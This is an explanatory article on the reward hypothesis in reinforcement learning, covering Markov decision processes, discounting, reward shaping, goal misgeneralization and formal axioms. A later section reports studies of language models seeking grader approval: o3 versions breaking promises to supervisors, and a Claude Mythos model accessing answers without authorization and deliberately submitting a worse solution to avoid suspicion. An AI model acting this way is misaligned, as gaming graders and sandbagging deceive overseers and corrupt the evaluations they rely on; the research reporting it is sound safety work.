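# The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning and the assumption that the environment supplies correct rewards

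## Agents, rewards and the statement of the hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right action. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing, and over many trials it changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to making the expected total of such a number as large as possible. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, put it forward in 2004, and Michael Littman of Brown University has taught it since. If the hypothesis is true, a designer (the person or group whose goal the agent should serve) can state any goal by finding the right rewards to give.

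### The loop of agent and environment

At each step, the agent makes an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward and a new observation. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, so a robot's environment usually includes its own motors and battery. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which may specify one action for each situation or give each available action a probability. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards.

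An agent often can't determine its situation from its current observation alone. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door may appear in many places, and each place may call for a different action. Theorists therefore distinguish the observation from the state, which is a summary of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. Once the agent knows the state, the earlier history adds nothing to its predictions. This is called the Markov property. A designer can sometimes achieve it by adding information to the summary. A single screen of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and Bochman (2022), in *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of student notes on an online course, mentions that programs for Atari games used the last four screens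 together as the state.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process puts the loop into mathematics. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a table of probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which the next subsection explains. The table gives the chance that one state follows another when the agent takes a certain action:

P(s′ | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

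In words: if the state at step t is s and the agent does a, then s′ comes next with this probability. The reward function gives the reward that the agent can expect for the same move:

R(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Both formulas depend only on the current state and action. A reward that depends on the latest step and not on earlier history is called a Markov reward.

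A standard teaching example, which Bochman works through, is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The process has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but uses up the battery. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery lasts with probability β and the robot keeps whatever it finds. Otherwise the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. From these probabilities and rewards, a computer can work out when the robot should search and when it should recharge. The designer chose the −3, and that choice makes one rescue cancel out the reward for three cans.

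When the agent sees only observations and must infer the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Murphy treats the fully observed process as the special case in which the observation and the state are the same. Exact solutions are usually infeasible in the partially observable case, because the agent must track a probability for every state it might be in. His diagrams place the source of the reward inside the agent in the general picture but in the environment in the formal definition, and this choice later becomes a matter of dispute.

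### Return, discount factor and value

A reward is a verdict on one step. The agent's aim concerns the whole run, and so the theory needs a way of adding rewards up. The return from step t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes.

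Murphy gives two reasons for using a discount factor. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step for ever would add up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Second, it gives early rewards more weight than late ones, which encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues at each step, with a probability of 1 − γ that it stops. For a controller that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. Tasks that end after a known number of steps do not need discounting, and for tasks that never end, some researchers maximize the average reward per step instead.

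Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 on the step at which it reaches a goal and 0 on every other step, with γ = 0.9. If it arrives at step three, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the return from the start is 0.9² = 0.81. If it arrives at step five, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The exponent is one less than the number of steps because the formula does not discount the next reward. Murphy instead uses the full number of steps as the exponent, so a goal 15 steps away with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, where the formula above gives 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87. The difference multiplies every return by the same factor, so it cannot change which behaviour is best.

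Chance enters through the value of a policy. The value of a state s under a policy π is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, π]

Suppose that the three-step route crosses a loose floor, so that the robot gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays stuck for good. The five-step route is safe. At γ = 0.9, the short route has a value of 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567 and the long route about 0.656, so the long route is better. At γ = 0.5, the short route has a value of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and the long route 0.0625, so the short route is better. The ranking switches where γ² = 0.7, at a γ of about 0.84. In a case like this, whoever sets the discount factor is defining part of the goal, because they are deciding how great a risk of never arriving is acceptable to save two steps.

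An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of any other policy, whatever state the agent starts from. At least one such policy exists in any process with finitely many states and actions. It is easier to find because the values of successive states are related. The return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. On the safe route, the last state before the goal has the value 1, the state before that 0.9, and the one before that 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A single reward at the end of a long task can therefore guide the decisions at its beginning. Many learning algorithms use this relation directly, correcting their estimate for one state with their estimate for the next instead of waiting for the task to end.

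### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea that a machine might learn from something like pleasure and pain is about as old as the electronic computer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". When Turing's machine had no settled action for a situation, it would try one at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Edward Thorndike had already stated the principle in psychology in 1911. His law of effect says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if it brought satisfaction, and less likely if it brought discomfort. In the 1970s the physiologist A. Harry Klopf proposed that single neurons also behave this way, each seeking a local analogue of pleasure. Barto worked on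 a project at the University of Massachusetts to evaluate Klopf's idea, and Sutton joined him there as a graduate student.

Unlike these proposals about how learning works, the reward hypothesis is about what goals are, so someone could accept it while thinking that Thorndike was wrong about animals. It also does not equate reward with feeling good. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who puts up with painful training for a later achievement. Here the reward favors training despite the pain. Sutton and Haas did not agree on exactly how pain and reward are related.

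According to the reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can always be "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum" of "a received scalar signal", which is the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) attribute it to Sutton in 2004, the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, and a lecture by Littman that they date to 2017. Credit for the wording varies a little. In the slides for their conference talk, Bowling and colleagues put Sutton's and Littman's names together under the hypothesis.

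A scalar is a single number, the cumulative sum is the return, and the expected value is the average used to define the value of a policy. The hypothesis does not mention a discount factor, so it leaves open how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Well thought of" seems to require only a good description of the goal, not that anything with a goal keep an internal count of rewards. The word "all" makes the hypothesis bold, because it extends the claim beyond goals that clearly fit, such as winning at chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw nothing. Bowling and colleagues later gave each phrase a formal reading and asked what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true of it.

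They also explain why the hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both this description and the reward hypothesis must conclude that a solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine. The reward hypothesis is close to, but distinct from, the later and more famous "reward-is-enough" hypothesis of David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors (2021), which says that intelligence and its abilities serve the maximization of reward. The later hypothesis is about where abilities come from, while Sutton's 2004 sentence is about what goals are. University courses still teach the two side by side, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), a lecture at Edinburgh. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho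 and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among three "dogmas" that have shaped the field. David Abel co-wrote the lecture, this critique and the formal study by Bowling and colleagues.

### Three premises

According to Bochman, Littman told his students that anyone who accepts the hypothesis still has to work out which rewards an agent should maximize and how to build algorithms that maximize them. Most research in the field is on the algorithms. Using rewards to get a machine to do what its designer wants depends on three premises, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

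A reward must be able to express the goal. The can-collecting robot's goal becomes harder to express when the people in the office add that it should not interrupt meetings, should treat everyone's desk alike and should not throw away a can that someone has kept for sentimental reasons. The hypothesis implies that some assignment of numbers to steps captures all of these requirements and the trade-offs between them, but it does not provide a way to find that assignment.

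Second, the correct reward must reach the agent. In the usual diagram, an arrow carries the reward from the environment to the agent, and the theory takes that reward as given. But in the office, someone has to decide what earns a point, write that down, and fit a sensor to count cans, and the sensor may count one can twice. Bowling and colleagues allow the goal to belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does and supplies the reward signal from outside, but they assume that this signal reflects the designer's preferences.

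Finally, an agent trained on the correct reward must learn to pursue what the reward stands for. Training produces a policy that scored well in the situations it met, which may not be the optimal policy that the mathematics defines. Suppose every can in the training office was red. A policy of collecting cans and a policy of collecting small red objects would have earned the same rewards there, and the designer would find out which one the robot had learned only when it went to work in another building.

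## Giving an agent rewards instead of instructions

Littman introduced the reward hypothesis in a lecture by extending the proverb about teaching a man to fish, according to Bochman's student notes. Giving a man a fish stands for traditional programming. Teaching him to fish stands for supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples of right answers. Giving him a need for fish stands for reinforcement learning, because he will then work out for himself how to get fish.

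To program the can-collecting robot, the designer has to write down what it should do in every situation it may meet, including when a can is under a desk where a person is working. To train it by example, the designer only has to do the job, say by steering the robot by remote control for a few days, and need not be able to explain how. To train it by reward, the designer only has to recognize a collected can. The less the designer knows about how to do the job, the more the robot has to discover, which has its own drawbacks.

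### Feedback that instructs and feedback that evaluates

Instructive feedback specifies the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback scores the action the learner took but does not show whether another would have scored higher. If the robot looks for cans in the kitchen and receives a reward of 1, it cannot tell from that reward whether it would have received 3 in the canteen. Barto explains that a learner with only evaluative feedback must therefore try alternatives and compare the results.

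Suppose a combination lock has four dials with ten digits each. Someone who is told the code has been given an instruction and can open the lock on the first attempt. Someone without the code has to explore, trying combinations with no feedback except whether the lock opens, and needs about 5,000 attempts on average. The lock also illustrates the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961: how to divide the credit for a result among the many decisions that produced it. An attempt with three right digits fails in the same way as an attempt with none. If each dial clicked at its right digit, at most 40 attempts would be enough.

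Most tasks are harder than the lock because the same action can succeed one day and fail the next, and its effects may be delayed. Barto points out that an evaluation generally reflects everything the system has done so far, not only its latest action. Exploration can also do damage. A robot that learns from rewards discovers the −3 for a flat battery by letting its battery run flat. A robot that copies a careful operator may never have to do this, but the operator's examples won't make it better than the operator.

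A reward can amount to an instruction. Suppose the designer gives the robot +1 whenever it takes the action the designer would have taken and −1 otherwise. Formally this is reinforcement learning, and the policy with the highest return is the designer's own. But the designer had to know the right action in every state to write this reward. If only two actions are available, the robot can infer the right one even from a −1. If there are ten, a −1 rules out only one of them, so the robot still has to explore to find an action the designer already knew. Rewards require less knowledge from the designer than instructions do when they depend on results that people can check more easily than they can produce, such as a won game or a finished proof. Many reward functions lie somewhere in between, with some points for the result and some for going about it in an approved way.

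### Two ways to write "reach the goal"

Even a designer who rewards only the result can express the same goal in more than one way. According to Bochman, Littman compared two. With a goal reward, the agent receives +1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With an action penalty, it receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Littman objected that the goal reward conveys no urgency, and that the action penalty causes trouble if the agent has a small chance of getting stuck and never arriving.

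Suppose a robot can take either a three-step route, on which it has a 1% chance of getting stuck forever, or a safe ten-step route.

| Reward | Discount factor | Value of the 3-step route | Value of the safe 10-step route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | none (γ = 1) | 0.99 | 1 |
| +1 at the goal | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| −1 per step | none (γ = 1) | −∞ | −10 |
| −1 per step | 0.9 | −2.78 | −6.51 |

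With an undiscounted goal reward, the value of a route is the probability of reaching the goal. The robot takes the safe route, but a safe route of a thousand steps would have the same value. In a maze, such a robot may not improve at all, because any policy that eventually gets out, even random wandering, already receives the maximum reward.

If the penalty of −1 per step is undiscounted, a robot that stays stuck forever has a return of minus infinity, so even a 1% chance of getting stuck makes a route's expected return minus infinity. The safe route would be better even if it took a million steps and the risk on the short one were one in a billion. If every route carries some risk of getting stuck, every route is worth minus infinity and the robot has no basis for choosing.

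A discount factor removes the infinity. At γ = 0.9, being stuck for ever costs 10 in total, so the short route is worth 0.99 × (−2.71) + 0.01 × (−10), or about −2.78. Both encodings now favor the short route. They would agree about any other pair of routes too, because for every run

return with penalties = (γ × return with goal reward − 1) / (1 − γ)

This multiplies one return by a positive number and subtracts a constant, which doesn't change how returns are ranked. The choice between the two encodings matters only without discounting.

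With discounting, the better route depends on γ. The two routes tie when γ⁷ = 0.99, or γ is about 0.9986. At 0.99, a common setting, the robot accepts a 1% chance of never arriving to save seven steps. Ending every run after a fixed number of steps also affects which route is better. With undiscounted penalties, the short route is better if runs end after fewer than 703 steps and worse if they last longer. A programmer may set this limit just to save computing time, but it also determines how large the penalty for getting stuck is.

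### Rewards for subgoals

When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an agent that explores at random may never receive one. A designer can help by rewarding progress along the way. Bochman suggests that a chess program would learn faster with small rewards for winning material or controlling the center, but he warns that it might then concentrate on the center rather than on winning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls this practice reward shaping and defines it as changing the reward to speed up learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy", a condition that some added rewards don't meet.

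Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, one step from a room, and the goal is one step further, inside the room. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. To encourage the robot, the designer adds a reward of 0.5 each time it enters the room. Walking straight to the goal now earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Stepping in and out of the room forever earns 0.5 on every second step, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy now never reaches the goal.

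Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus never has this effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that estimates how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted bonuses over a run are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded and the state in which a run ends has potential 0. This total is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

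If the room has a potential of 0.5 and the corridor and the goal have 0, entering the room earns a bonus of 0.45 and leaving it gives a penalty of 0.5. One trip in and out earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Walking to the goal earns 0.45 on the first step and 1 − 0.5 on the second, for a discounted return of 0.9, the same as without any bonus. The robot gets some of its reward earlier and less at the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form makes a wrong policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who does not know the environment well cannot rely on such a bonus.

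Choosing a good potential requires knowledge of the task. If the designer knew the true value of every state under the best policy and used that as the potential, the right action would score 0 on average at each step and every worse action would score less than 0. Such rewards would nearly be disguised instructions again, and a designer who knew that much could have programmed the robot directly. A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it slower to find.

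### "Reward is enough"

In the proverb, the need for fish produces the skill of fishing. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to intelligence as a whole. It proposes that perception, memory, language, social intelligence and other abilities can all arise from maximizing one reward, provided that the world is complex enough to demand them. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to tell good nuts from bad, choose where to store them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had been making such points since at least the 1980s, according to Hanson, who interviewed him in a 2021 conversation that AIhub published.

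Silver and colleagues take their main evidence from games. Earlier researchers working on the board game Go had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all of these abilities together and discovered new openings. Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent in a richer world that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company.

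This proposal is about abilities, not goals, so it could be true even if the reward hypothesis were false. Someone could think that no reward captures fairness and still agree that the pebble collector would become clever. Someone could also think that rewards can express every goal but that no practical learner will become generally intelligent by pursuing a reward.

A critic might object that the proposal is circular. For any behavior, someone can invent a reward that it maximizes, as with the +1 for each prescribed action, so saying that intelligent behavior maximizes reward seems empty. Silver and colleagues accept that any behavior can be encoded this way, but reply that their claim is much stronger because it concerns abilities that arise without anyone having chosen the reward to produce them. This reply is good but incomplete. If a pebble collector in a complex world learned only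 to sweep the beach, that would be evidence against their claim, but a defender could then say that the world was not complex enough to require more. The claim is testable only if someone specifies beforehand which environments are complex enough.

Silver and colleagues also distinguish what a perfect maximizer would need from what a learner will achieve. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* raises a difficulty using the example of a young songbird, which sings badly at first. A low reward for each bad note helps the bird correct the note, but it could also teach the bird to stop practicing. The essay's solution is to send one reward signal to the part of the brain that controls the song and another to the part that decides how to spend the day. Silver and colleagues could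 answer that both signals serve a single larger goal, such as reproduction. That would save their hypothesis, but designing a working learner would still involve more than one reward.

If many different rewards lead to similar abilities, a designer can learn very little from an agent's skill about whether the reward was the right one.

### Imitation before reward

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, start by learning to imitate people. They are trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in vast amounts of human writing. Sutton thinks this is the wrong place to start, and explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*.

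Sutton argues that a goal concerns the world outside the system. Predicting text does not change the text, so he does not consider it a goal. Without a goal, he reasons, no output is the right one, so a model cannot have prior knowledge of which output is right. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so the agent can check any advice by acting on it. He therefore rejects the common view that text gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience later.

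Patel defended that view by arguing that training on text allows a model to get some answers right some of the time, and that rewards can then improve it. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to computation than to learning what happens in the physical world.

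The concession weakens his argument. He may be right that text prediction supplies no goal, but what a model learns before it has a goal can still be useful once it has one. Early imitation reduces the exploration needed later, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will soon receive a reward to learn from, while a program that produced random letters would almost never receive one.

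Sutton also argues from history. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" observed that methods that make better use of computation kept outperforming methods built on human knowledge. He agreed with Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it always had been in practice. He therefore expects language models to be outperformed in the same way, and the next few years may test that prediction.

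They also disagreed about whether text prediction is already a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Patel suggested that it is, because the model predicts a word and then gets feedback on whether it was right. But this feedback is instructive, because it gives the right word. They disagreed about how children learn, too. Patel thinks children learn a great deal by imitation, and he mentioned the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He said that an infant waving its arms has no examples of the right muscle movements to copy.

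Many language models now go through both stages, but it is unclear how much the second adds. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning, describes training with rewards as slightly shifting the model's existing habits toward higher-scoring outputs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a finding that rewards mostly activated ways of reasoning the model had already learned from text, such as working through a problem in code. Both accounts support Patel's view that a good starting point is valuable. They are also compatible with Sutton's doubt that a model trained this way will go far beyond what people have written, although neither survey shows that such a limit exists.

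### What the trained agent pursues

Even when the reward is correct, training may produce a policy that optimizes for something else. AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

His argument depends on what a reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for training a neural network as a policy, each action leads to an adjustment of the network's weights θ:

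change in θ = α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action aₜ more likely in the state sₜ. The return Gₜ and a small constant α set the size of the adjustment. If the return is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. Suppose the office robot could get more reward by shaking the sensor that counts cans. If it never shakes the sensor, no adjustment will reinforce that behavior, and the robot will go on collecting cans.

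Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably give up the task to get the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza for the reward. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) would not come to value reward above all else and for its own sake.

Critics replied that training favors whatever scores highest. If an agent understands its situation well, choosing actions because they will bring reward should score at least as well as trying to do the task, and better wherever the reward and the task differ. Over time, training should therefore favor agents that seek reward. Turner's supporters answered that an agent that already cares about the task may never try the actions that would reveal the difference. That answer works only if the reward and the task agree almost perfectly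 during early training, which is a strong assumption. Other critics pointed to agents that learn to predict their rewards and plan to increase them. Such agents much more plausibly aim at reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to algorithms that, like REINFORCE, adjust a policy without a model that predicts rewards.

Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that drives learning from the states that the agent has learned to bring about. After a company stops training an agent, only the states it has learned to bring about guide it. In an animal that learns all its life, both kinds of goal operate at once. On this account, reward is the goal of the training and may or may not become the agent's goal.

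In the best-known experiments on this question, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games with correct rewards and then changed the games slightly. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, includes an experiment with CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

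The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, states the condition using two reward functions. The agent behaves in both the old and the new setting as if it were maximizing a substitute reward R′, but this also maximizes the true reward R only in the old setting. Langosco and colleagues took the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which applies it to any kind of machine learning and requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

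An agent that pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that lacks ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world may even make things worse, because the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means to the reward. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever led to reward.

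In one of their maze experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It is not clear that this was a failure, because the training reward had never distinguished the color from the shape. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward for the coin was the same in the new levels, but the agent did not pursue it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably.

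These agents were small networks that learned from the pixels of a game and had no concept of a reward. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that describes rewards, tests and graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such a model starts to aim for a favorable judgment from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

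This is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

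A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests that set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers, the model on average increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to invented documents in general. However, the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the results all come from one training run.

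Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other models. According to Anthropic's documents, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Experiments from 2025 found that models trained to cheat on tests (reward hacking) also behaved worse in situations unlike those they were trained on. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, such training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

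These results count against the strong form of Turner's conclusion. In one example, a user asked o3 for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because attached data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model sought reward without doing the task, which fits Turner's definition, but the researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often this happens. Turner could reply that the model may seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues accept his more modest point, that a model can consistently earn high rewards without representing reward. Whether a model represents reward seems to depend on the model and on how long it has trained.

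The remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. Putting a few coins in unusual places helped because an agent that always ran right missed them and lost reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward when training becomes more varied, so Højmark and colleagues argue that training cannot penalize it.

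## When a goal can be written as a reward

Bowling and colleagues interpreted Sutton's sentence formally and arrived at five conditions on goals, which they call axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth for goals that unfold over time. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five axioms.

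### What each phrase means

Bowling and colleagues take "goals and purposes" to mean a preference relation over histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, where each step t consists of the agent's observation and the action it took next. Because chance affects what happens, the relation ranks gambles, which are probability distributions over histories. A ⪰ B means gamble A is at least as good as gamble B, and A ~ B means they are equally good.

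This ranking does not depend on the environment, so it covers histories in which the can-collecting robot finds a can in every room, even if the office has only three cans. The office limits which histories are possible, and the robot has to find out how to bring about good ones. In 2021, David Abel and other researchers instead ranked policies directly, for example by dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues object that if the goal is already a policy, the agent has little left to compute except how to carry it out.

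Comparing policies requires a rule that extends preferences over histories to policies. A policy and an environment together produce a gamble over histories of each length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its gamble is always at least as good. Suppose one robot charges its battery for ten steps and then collects two cans per step, while another collects one can per step from the start. The first robot draws level at step 20 and stays ahead from step 21, so its policy is better if only the number of cans matters. If the robots kept overtaking each other forever, neither policy would count as at least as good as the other. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule natural but "just one choice".

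The "cumulative sum" is the return, with a discount factor that may differ from step to step, an idea that Bowling and colleagues take from the computer scientist Martha White. The value of a policy over n steps is the expected value of

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

up to the nth reward. This one formula covers the usual ways of adding up rewards. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every step, it gives the ordinary discounted return. If γ(t) is always 1, it gives the plain total, and a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually has the higher total. A γ(t) of 0 marks the end of a game, because it multiplies every later reward by 0.

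The word "received" can be read in two ways. If the goal is subjective, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations and actions, whereas if the goal is objective, a designer computes the reward from the designer's observations and sends it to the agent. For example, if the robot is supposed to keep the office staff happy, its camera may not show whether it is succeeding, but a designer who reads the complaints can score its performance. For an objective goal, the axioms apply to the designer's preferences over histories of the designer's observations.

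By a strict standard, a reward expresses a goal well if it ranks every pair of policies as the goal does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the goal is only a prescribed action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the reward can be given for taking that action. For a robot that collects cans, a full ranking also has to place a policy that misses one can above a policy that sets fire to the kitchen. The order of the policies below the best one matters in practice because learners often end up with one of them.

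### The four axioms of rational choice

Completeness requires that for any gambles A and B, either A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, because indifference means that both hold. Completeness fails if someone has no view on how justice ranks against mercy, an example that Bowling and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Transitivity requires that if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C, which rules out cycles. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three fewer pennies.

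Independence concerns mixtures. For any gamble C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ⪰ B if and only if

pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C

where pA + (1 − p)C is the gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose a dinner guest prefers fish to chicken, but the kitchen may run out of both and serve soup instead. The guest should still order the fish. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already decided but nobody has seen the result. If there is only soup, the order makes no difference, and if there is not, fish is better.

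Continuity requires that if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. If a music fan prefers a front-row seat to a balcony seat, and a balcony seat to missing the concert, there must be some probability of getting the front row and otherwise missing the concert that makes the fan indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed balcony seat. A person who would refuse any risk of some terrible outcome, however small, violates this axiom.

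The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem states that a preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ⪰ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The axioms also show how to find the numbers. If the front-row seat has a utility of 1 and missing the concert has a utility of 0, a break-even probability of 0.6 gives the balcony seat a utility of 0.6. An even chance of the front row or the balcony is then worth 0.8. Someone who knew only the order of the three outcomes could not work out whether the fan prefers the balcony to an even chance of the front row or missing the concert. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale, but once they are fixed, the fan's preferences determine every other utility.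 These utilities measure which risks a person would accept for an outcome, not necessarily how much pleasure it gives.

### A reward that needs the whole history

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are already enough to write any such goal as a sum of rewards. Let the reward for a step t after a history h be the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When these rewards are summed without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, as the potentials did in the bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell. The sum is the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty history. Because the utility of the empty history is the same for every policy, maximizing the expected sum maximizes expected utility.

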